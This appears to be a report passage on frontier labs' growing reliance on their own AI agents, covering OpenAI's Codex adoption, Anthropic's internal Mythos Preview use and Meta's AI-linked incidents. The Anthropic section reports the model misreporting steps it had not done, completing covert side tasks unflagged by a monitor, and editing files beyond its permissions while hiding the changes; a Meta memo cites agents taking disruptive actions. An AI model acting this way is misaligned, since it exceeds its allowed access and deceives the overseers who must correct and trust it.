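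Brockman mentioned no quota and no penalty in performance reviews, and there are no public reports that OpenAI introduced either. He asked staff to turn to agents first for technical work, so they had no usage count to inflate. But employees would still have felt some pressure, since OpenAI's president had announced the goal publicly and the company sells Codex to other companies.

### How the recommended steps reshape work

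Brockman also said he had recommended that OpenAI's teams keep an instruction file called AGENTS.md for every project and update it whenever the agent gets something wrong. Codex reads this file before it starts work. An agent may begin a task with no memory of the last one, so it can repeat a mistake unless an engineer writes down a warning. For example, Codex might keep editing a file that another program regenerates every night, wiping out the edits. An engineer can add a warning about this to AGENTS.md, where every agent on the project can read it.

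Teams should also list the internal tools they rely on and make them usable by agents. Many companies build these tools as web pages for people to click through, but agents work better with typed commands or a direct connection to the data. If an engineer has to copy figures from a dashboard into Codex by hand, the agent can't do the whole job. OpenAI seems to have made a lot of progress on connecting agents to its tools. It says 95% of its own active users work each week with plugins, which combine instructions with access to systems such as a customer database, compared with 21% at the outside firms it considers most advanced and 9% at typical ones.

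Brockman also wanted codebases structured for agents, with fast tests and clear boundaries between components. An agent can check its work up to 120 times an hour if the tests take 30 seconds, but only three times if they take 20 minutes. Clear boundaries let it change one component without having to understand the whole program.

Finally, a human had to be accountable for all code that teams merged into the shared codebase. Reviewers were to hold agent-written code to at least the same standard as human-written code. This guards against engineers submitting code that nobody has understood and blaming the agent when it breaks.

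The steps could have a more lasting effect than any leaderboard because they change the workplace for everyone, including staff who would rather not use agents. But most of them would also help a rival's agent, which could read the same instruction files and run the same tests. They make OpenAI more dependent on agents in general, and only indirectly on any particular model.

### A product with no hand-written code

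*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how one team at OpenAI had already spent five months building a software product for internal use without typing any of the code. A harness is the set of tools, instructions and checks around a model that lets it work as an agent. The engineers began with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex wrote everything in it, including the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md.

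Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributed this to the environment, which lacked the tools and structure Codex needed to work towards a large goal. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what it was missing and had it build that, rather than writing the code themselves or simply telling it to try again.

A major limitation was that Codex could not see the results of its own work. As it produced more code, people could no longer test it all by hand, so the team let the agent start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a web browser and read its logs. Codex could then reproduce a fault, fix it and check the fix. Some tasks ran for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

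The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file, AGENTS.md, but the text crowded out the task and nobody kept it up to date. The engineers replaced it with about 100 lines that pointed Codex to more detailed documents. They also had to write down decisions they had made in chat or in meetings, because Codex could not otherwise learn about them.

To keep the code orderly, the team divided it into layers and limited which other layers each one could depend on. Automatic checks enforced these rules, and their error messages included instructions for Codex on how to fix violations. Lopopolo wrote that a company would normally postpone such a strict design until it had hundreds of engineers, but this team started with three and grew to seven.

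By February 2026 the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. The team estimated that building it took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. The team had no comparison group, though, and people would probably have written a smaller program.

People could not have read much of the code closely. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At the reported average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for about 2,300 new lines daily. Human review was optional, and the team had handed almost all reviewing to other agents, with Codex often merging its own work.

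This conflicts somewhat with the accountability rule Brockman had published only days earlier. An engineer can take responsibility for code without reading it, much as a manager does for a department's work. But Brockman also wanted engineers to understand what they submitted, and at 2,300 lines a day they can hardly understand more than the outline.

Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team later wrote its preferences into the repository as rules and set background agents to look for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether such a codebase would stay coherent over several years.

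If OpenAI had withdrawn Codex, seven engineers would have had to maintain a million lines of code that none of them had written. They would have depended heavily on agents, though not necessarily on Codex, since another capable agent could have used the same documents and checks. A conventional team could return to working by hand more easily because its members wrote at least some of the code.

### How Codex displaced ChatGPT

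Probably few teams at OpenAI went that far, but Codex spread through the whole company in the first half of 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared Codex and ChatGPT by how many output tokens (the text a model writes) each produced for OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and individual customers. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and The Next Web pointed out that every statistic came from the company selling the product.

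Until August 2025, the average OpenAI worker produced less than 10% of these tokens with Codex, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The average engineer was using mostly Codex by December and passed 90% by March 2026. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January, but their share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. Legal, finance and recruiting all made Codex their main AI tool around that time.

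Engineers were therefore switching before Brockman published his targets, and the fastest change among lawyers and recruiters came after his deadline. His post was also about technical tasks, not their work. Johnston and colleagues noted that the period coincided with a wider internal effort to spread Codex, including training sessions, but the product was also improving. The effects of encouragement and product improvements cannot be separated without a comparison group of staff who had the same tools but no encouragement.

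OpenAI also placed no limit on how much AI its staff could use, whereas Microsoft set budgets for its divisions. OpenAI employees could therefore try an agent on a task it might fail at without worrying about the cost. In one week in June, only 10.7% of OpenAI's Codex users never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with about two-thirds of users at outside organisations. At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents running at once.

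Some employees used Codex for work they might not have been able to do themselves. Engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with it. A recruiter who has Codex write a program to sort applications may be unable to fix that program without an agent.

### Why the average is 85% and the total is 99.8%

By June 2026, the average OpenAI worker generated more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex, and Codex accounted for 99.8% of all the tokens that staff generated. The percentages differ because the first counts every worker equally, while the second gives more weight to workers who generated more tokens.

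In a hypothetical company of ten people, nine generate 10,000 tokens each, 83% of them in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT, and the tenth generates 10 million, all in Codex. The average of the ten workers' Codex shares is (9 × 83% + 100%) / 10, or about 85%. But Codex's share of the company's total is about 99.8%, because only 15,300 of the 10.09 million tokens come from ChatGPT. If the heavy user left, that share would fall to 83%.

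The gap was much larger at outside organisations, where many people did not use Codex at all.

| Group, June 2026 | Codex share for the average user | Codex share of the group's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI staff | over 85% | 99.8% |
| Engineers at outside organisations | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal staff at outside organisations | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The average better reflects how ordinary employees work. It is also the more impressive finding for OpenAI, because a few enthusiasts could not have produced it alone.

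Neither percentage measures how much of the company's work is done with Codex. An engineer who wrote code by hand for a month and asked Codex one question would have a Codex share of 100%. So the study can't show whether OpenAI met Brockman's first target, which was about using agents instead of editors and terminals, not instead of ChatGPT.

### Agent-workdays and research output

OpenAI published more direct evidence about its researchers in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday.

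Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculated that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. One agent cannot run for 24.8 hours in a day, so the figure reflects several running in parallel, including subagents that other agents start. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output", but the figure counts hours of running time and doesn't measure output.

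Suppose a researcher has one agent watch a training run for eight hours while another spends eight hours on code that turns out to be useless. Together they add two agent-workdays. The first may have saved the researcher a day of checking, or it may have done a job that an automatic alarm would have done as well. The second only created work for whoever had to find the fault. A faster agent would also log less time for the same result, so better tools could lower the figure.

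The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600 a month, about 42 times the median of $300 reported for Microsoft. Supplying its own staff presumably costs OpenAI less than these list prices. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

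Use kept growing quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November, put October's figures at 5.7 agent-workdays of runtime and median spending of $2,400 a day. Runtime had less than doubled since August, while median spending had roughly quadrupled. Median spending may have grown faster because ordinary researchers were catching up with the heaviest users, or because staff had moved to models with a higher price per token. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

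Most of this growth came after Brockman's deadline. Before June, agents still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If his targets contributed, it was probably by getting tools and codebases ready for staff to use once the agents improved, rather than by changing people's habits by the end of March.

Success rates are a better measure of useful work than runtime. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

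That fraction covers only successful tasks. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and completed 40, people would have intervened in more than 20 of the 40, leaving fewer than 20 that the agents finished alone. An intervention might be a short correction or a complete change of approach, so the count does not measure how much work the person did.

The Rundown AI reported that by October agents were completing 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate had doubled from 23% to 46%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from their better sense of what agents can do. Results still varied by type of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

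Agents also did very little high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents. The decline in questions on one of OpenAI's internal help channels is firmer evidence that agents had replaced something people used to do.

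In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that staff would badly miss the agents, but the trade was hypothetical, and people may give up colleagues more readily in a survey than they would in practice.

### How much of this involved unreleased models

The earlier evidence mostly concerns models that customers could use. In his February post, Brockman praised Codex with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had documented publicly on 11 December 2025 in its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Lopopolo's team began with GPT-5, also a public model, but may have moved to newer models over the five months.

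Johnston and colleagues reasoned that if adoption depended only on a model's ability, use would be similar wherever the same model was available, so the large differences between groups must come from training, management and access to company systems. But they divided usage by product, not by model, which doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff had stronger models inside Codex than its customers did. If they did, the models would account for part of the difference.

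OpenAI did not split the September figures by model either. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra only days before that report, but had already included the model in its research workloads in July and August, under security restrictions for some of that time. Those workloads were reinforcement-learning runs in which researchers trained and tested Astra, so they don't show whether researchers also used it to write their code.

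The spending figures do not resolve the question. An unreleased model has no API price, so OpenAI must have either excluded such models from the figures or assigned them a price. By September, it could have applied Astra's public price to August usage.

OpenAI can also test a new model on its employees' work without anybody relying on the model, because the test needs only records of their tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that its model Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models.

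Mink argued in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models, combined with large budgets for running them, could help a laboratory stay ahead. OpenAI's reports document the large budgets well but do not establish how much early access contributed.

The October figures are similarly ambiguous. Customers had GPT-6 Astra by then, but OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) only on 17 November, so any staff who used GPT-6.2 in October were using an unreleased model. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If Codex was running GPT-6 Astra at the time, and this was before September, OpenAI used one unreleased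 model to help design the next. If it was later, outside developers could have used the same model, though without OpenAI's internal code and data.

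## Anthropic: staff reliance on a model before its release

OpenAI's figures don't show which models its staff were using. Anthropic has named one model that its employees used before its public release, and has given the date they got access. Anthropic is also a useful comparison with Microsoft, Google and Meta because *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 article about AI's role in its own work, describes very heavy use but mentions no quota, leaderboard or review criterion for it.

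Anthropic wrote, "We don't reward people for how many lines of code they write", and added that output had risen simply because staff were using AI to write more code. The statement rules out only rewards based on line counts, so a manager could still consider AI use in a performance review.

### Six weeks before the announcement

Anthropic gave employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card (a public report on its abilities and risks). The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave a small number of partner organisations access for defensive security work.

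After the announcement, staff still had access to a stronger model than the public did. On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and conceded that the model did not match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, according to the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Much of the work was coding and generating data. The model often ran as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human contact, and some of its applications used the company's computing resources. It had no permission to manage access controls, which determine who can open or change what.

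Anthropic considered six ways in which a model could do serious damage from inside the company, such as planting back doors in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It found that Mythos Preview, despite its limited permissions, had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved. The company judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on the model's apparent good behaviour, monitoring and the limits on its permissions.

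The system card says that as the model proved reliable, staff gave it wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. No manager needed to order this, because people tend to supervise a tool less once it stops making obvious mistakes, and they then rely on it more for their work.

### What Anthropic checked first

Anthropic let staff start using earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because it worried that a misaligned model, one acting on aims its developers did not intend, could harm the company from within its own systems.

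Only a small group could use the model that day, while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents to see how the new model would respond. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out and that it was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them.

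The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only after staff had begun using the model under monitoring. One early version, for example, found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure its edits would not appear in the change history. Anthropic saw attempts at concealment like this in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, all with early versions. It later concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long agent tasks, partly because serious failures are rare and a few testers working for one day see too few of them.

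The company plans to repeat the check with future models. A longer check would presumably catch more, but each extra day would keep a much better tool from the people building the next model.

### What 130 researchers were asked

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much.

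In the system card, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about four, which appears to be the same result, and noted that the answers varied widely. A few very large estimates raise a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers) less than they raise an ordinary average. For answers of 2, 4 and 8, the median and the geometric mean are both 4, while the ordinary average is 4.7.

The condition about projects removes one source of exaggeration, because staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. An engineer who builds ten small tools in a week, but would have built only one by hand, has not become ten times as productive at work the company needed.

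Anthropic still thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested. It wrote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and that METR had found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. To estimate the gain, a researcher who has used AI every day for a year has to imagine working without it. A task that shrank from two days to an hour is easier to recall than time spent waiting for experiments or checking the model's output. The respondents also worked for the company that built the model, and surveying 130 of them reduces random error but not a bias that most of them share.

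A bigger problem for judging dependence on Mythos Preview itself is that the poll compared it with working without AI. If the model had disappeared, staff would have gone back to Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity. If both surveys are taken at face value, losing Mythos Preview would have halved output, from four times the no-AI level to twice that level, whereas losing all AI would have cut it by three-quarters.

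This comparison is rough because the groups differ and the first was tiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had based its judgement of Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on those 16 people, because most of the automated tests were no longer hard enough for the model. In its own larger survey, METR (2026) came closer to measuring dependence by asking how much money people would hypothetically accept to go without AI tools.

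Tests of the two models also suggest that Opus 4.6 could have done part of Mythos Preview's work. In one test, Anthropic has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4.6 reached an average of 34 times the original speed and Mythos Preview about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. These multiples depend on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so they are a poor guide to real training runs. On an unpublished machine-learning problem set by outside testers, Opus 4.6 found two of the five key insights and Mythos Preview found four. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the same four. On work like that, going back to Opus 4.6, the public model, would have slowed staff considerably.

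### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

Anthropic estimated that the gain in productivity made its overall research progress less than twice as fast, rather than four times as fast, because computing power for experiments also limits the pace. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 critique from an AI safety research group, challenged both numbers. The author complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey and had not defined "productivity uplift", which could mean several things:

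- Everyone works four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- The company has four times as many equally skilled staff, which is worth much less.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The third can be true even when the first is far from true, because people choose their tasks partly based on what AI does well. Anthropic later published more about the poll's method in the Opus 4.7 system card.

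To turn a gain in working speed into a gain in progress, the critique uses a simple formula. If staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power for experiments, research speeds up by a factor of

L^0.55 × C^0.45.

With L = 4 and no extra computing power, that comes to about 2.15. The author credits research with about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the other third, so overall progress becomes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take an L of about 5.3, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies something near 40. The author says the exponents are guesses, and changing them changes the result a lot. But the gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated at twice the normal pace.

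The author guessed, with low confidence, that L was only about 1.55, which in the same formula makes progress about 18% faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20% in a podcast interview on 13 February. Both estimates are far below four times, though they concern different models because Amodei spoke before staff had Mythos Preview.

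The first weeks of use support the lower estimates. Several times, people at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first looked, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Using its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, the company found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which model it took as the turning point. DeepMind, by contrast, reported a steady rate in October. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI, though it admitted that it could not publish the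 details. The faster improvement also came before Mythos Preview was in use, so staff cannot have achieved it with that model.

### The June figures

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into production, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's code and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that ordinary software generates automatically.

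Google had reached 75% a month earlier, after telling its engineers to use AI. The companies may well calculate their figures differently, but if Anthropic has no comparable rule, its staff came to rely on AI at least as heavily without being told to.

The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Elsewhere in the article, the company states the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would not give exactly the same ratio because output was already rising in 2025.

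Taken together, the two figures can only be rough. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what that engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code than they did before they had agents, so much of that 20% was probably machine-written too.

The third figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It rose from 26% of sessions to 76% in the six months to May. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this work would normally take a person two to three days.

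A second Claude model graded these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The grader may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model it grades. Employees don't correct mistakes they fail to notice, so a session with a hidden error can be counted as a success. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month.

Anthropic did not break down the 80% or the eightfold increase by model. Its staff had Opus 4.7 as well as Mythos Preview by May, and some of the code must have come from models that any customer could use. The poll is based on opinion, but it is better evidence about the unreleased model because respondents were asked about Mythos Preview by name.

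### What people still did, and whether they could go back

Staff kept most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

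In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents complained of its poor judgement and its trouble managing vague, week-long tasks. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5, a newer model, was also well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

Before it had Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already raised the question of whether those engineers could return to working without AI. In a December 2025 study of its staff, based on a survey, interviews and Claude Code data, the company wrote that more capable AI improved productivity but raised questions about maintaining technical expertise and meaningful collaboration. It thought learning and mentoring might have to change. The most capable models when it collected the data were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which customers could also use, so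 these concerns did not come from early access.

By May 2026 one employee had not written any code for about five months, according to comments that Anthropic published with permission. Another missed colleagues asking each other for small favours, such as help with a script, now that they asked Claude instead. A third found the work meaningless when everything ran well and, when everything broke, had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose these remarks, so they don't show how common such feelings were.

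Anthropic is also moving code review to Claude. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become the bottleneck because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and many of them thought it roughly was by mid-2026. Engineers who only review code would get little practice writing it. If Anthropic then had to withdraw its newest model, they could switch to an older one far more easily than they could go back to coding by hand.

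## Signs of dependence: lost alternatives, software faults and restricted models

Usage figures can't show how well a company would cope without its AI tools. Better evidence comes from cases where staff stopped using an older source of help, AI-assisted work went wrong, or a company restricted one of its own models. All three have happened at frontier companies since late 2025, though most cases have more than one explanation.

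### Fewer questions for human experts

OpenAI's researchers can ask other teams for technical help in internal chat channels. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of daily questions in one of the main channels had fallen, and that it knew of no other human-run support channel that the questions had moved to. Several teams also held office hours, where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours, but OpenAI mentioned only one.

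OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at finding faults in its research infrastructure. A researcher whose training run crashes at night can give an agent the error log and may get an answer within minutes, instead of waiting for a colleague to wake up. But human experts stay in practice and learn which systems cause trouble by answering such questions. If the questions stop for long enough, the experts may no longer know those systems well, and new researchers may never learn whom to ask.

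OpenAI could still reverse this change easily, since the experts presumably still work there and a team could restart its office hours within days. More reliable infrastructure could also explain some of the decline, because researchers need less help when less breaks. There is fairly good evidence that agents have replaced some human help, but only weak evidence that researchers could no longer manage without them.

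### What AI assistance does to programmers' skills

Going back to working without AI is harder if people have lost the skills or never learned them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested this on 55 programming students, 29 with AI assistance and 26 without. The assisted students averaged 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for the others, and finished the third task in about half the time.

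The assisted students remembered much less of the code they submitted. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the other students. In a later test, 41% of the assisted students could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a narrow test, since a programmer can understand a program without remembering its exact wording. But *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also found that coding agents improved productivity and harmed understanding.

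Professional developers can have the same problem. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), 52 developers worked with or without AI and then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not saved a significant amount of time.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* also followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, practice records that suggested heavier reliance on AI went with slower improvement, but there was no such link among users on the rosters of two elite international contests. The paper suggests that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to practise better. Engineers at frontier companies are also highly selected, so they may resemble the elite contestants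 more than the ordinary users.

Larger reviews have not found a general loss of skill. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with a total of 1,069 learners and found no reliable effect on exam results. Three of those studies let students use AI during the exam, and the results depended strongly on whether AI was allowed.

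People probably learn less about code when AI writes it for them, but none of these studies shows that experienced engineers forget how to program. The more immediate risk for a frontier company may be that nobody knows its newest code well, as with the million-line product that OpenAI's engineers built without typing any of it.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR has had trouble measuring how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because many no longer want to work without it. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first (METR, 2026).

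The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers recorded how long each task took. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Developers | Trial began | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten from the original group | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
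| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the results alone don't establish that AI made the developers faster. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than these estimates, because developers kept some tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

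Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, while the other four take two hours each with AI and 20 hours each without it. The whole list takes 20 hours with AI and 92 hours without, a saving of 78%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. This is an extreme example, and METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

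METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Other developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long one task had taken.

The refusals are better evidence of dependence than the task times. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned to program long before these tools existed. They worked on their own open-source projects, and METR paid them the same rate for tasks with and without AI. Even so, one compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. They could presumably still do the work without AI, but they had come to find it unpleasantly slow. So people can grow attached to AI without an employer telling them to use it.

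### How much slower work might become

Studies disagree about how much speed a developer would lose without AI. An early GitHub experiment, in which 95 developers built a small web server, found that its Copilot assistant made them about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that this was the most repeated productivity figure in the material it reviewed. A later randomised trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that they gained 26% on average, but that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

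Maier and colleagues combined 14 productivity studies using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of results within the groups. The overall gain was 0.33, which means the average assisted developer would outperform about 63% of unassisted developers if results followed a bell curve. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory studies but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed reliably from zero.

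Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, while developers at work have to fit changes into old code and coordinate with colleagues. The studies also ended in 2025, and many tested assistants much weaker than the agents companies use now. Results depend on what researchers choose to count. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, but a typical study used only five.

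Estimates of how long people would need to reproduce everything they made with AI also overstate the loss, since people would not have done all of that work by hand. Epoch AI used language models to make such estimates and treated them as an upper limit on the time saved. A company that lost its agents would probably drop its least useful projects first, so the value of its work would fall less than the amount of code it produced.

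### Meta's bugs and the cancelled layoffs

Software faults can reveal a different kind of dependence, in which a company ships more AI-written work than its people can check or repair. Meta is the best-documented case because Reuters obtained many of its internal documents. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. According to the Reuters article *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), the plan was for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller teams supervising it.

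Meta executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60%. Product teams of 10 to 20 people would shrink to "pods" of three to five, and at least 11 units had introduced pods by June, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta planned layoffs for May and November, but Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round on the night of 19 May, hours before the first.

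The Next Web also listed changes from the previous year in Meta's own data:

| What Meta measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

These figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people. Code changes more than tripled while incidents rose by 40%, so incidents per code change fell by more than half. That comparison may make AI look better than it is, since agents can split the same work into many small changes. Incidents per new feature hardly changed, because incidents and features rose by roughly the same percentage.

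The time spent on incidents is more worrying because it rose faster than the number of incidents. The average incident took about 21% more staff time (1.70 divided by 1.40 is 1.21). Engineers may have needed longer to understand code written by an agent. The incidents may also have been more serious, or the teams handling them may have lost their most knowledgeable people.

Gergely Orosz thought staffing was the more likely explanation. Around the time of the May layoffs, Meta also moved 20% to 30% of the engineers on its infrastructure and product teams to data labelling. Some teams lost key engineers who knew their systems, and some shrank by 30% to 40%. He thought a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers, so a pod of three to five is too small.

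The May layoffs can't explain the first warnings, though, because those came earlier. In March, infrastructure teams linked reliability problems to the growing amount of AI-generated code, TechSpot reported. An internal post in April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". AI probably caused some of the incidents, while the loss of experienced staff may have made later ones more frequent or harder to fix. Meta could separate the two causes by comparing AI-written and human-written changes of similar size in teams that kept their staff, but it has not published such a comparison. It declined to comment on the internal data.

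Hackers also took over well-known Instagram accounts in June by exploiting Meta's AI customer-support bot. That was a fault in a product that used AI, and doesn't show that Meta's engineers had relied too heavily on AI to write it.

It is less clear that the bugs led Zuckerberg to cancel the November layoffs. WIRED linked the cancellation to the bugs and slow progress on agents, but Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* noted that Reuters did not establish why he changed his mind. Employees were also in revolt, and some investors were questioning Meta's AI spending. Andrew Bosworth posted the code figures in June, after the decision, although executives could have seen similar data earlier.

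Meta confirmed that it had planned two rounds of cuts and considered reductions of 60%, but said the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than the company had expected. Whatever his reasons, calling off the second round kept people who could take work back from the agents. If Meta had cut those teams by 60% and then found the agents inadequate, it would have had to hire and train replacements before it could reverse the change.

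### Amazon's disputed outages

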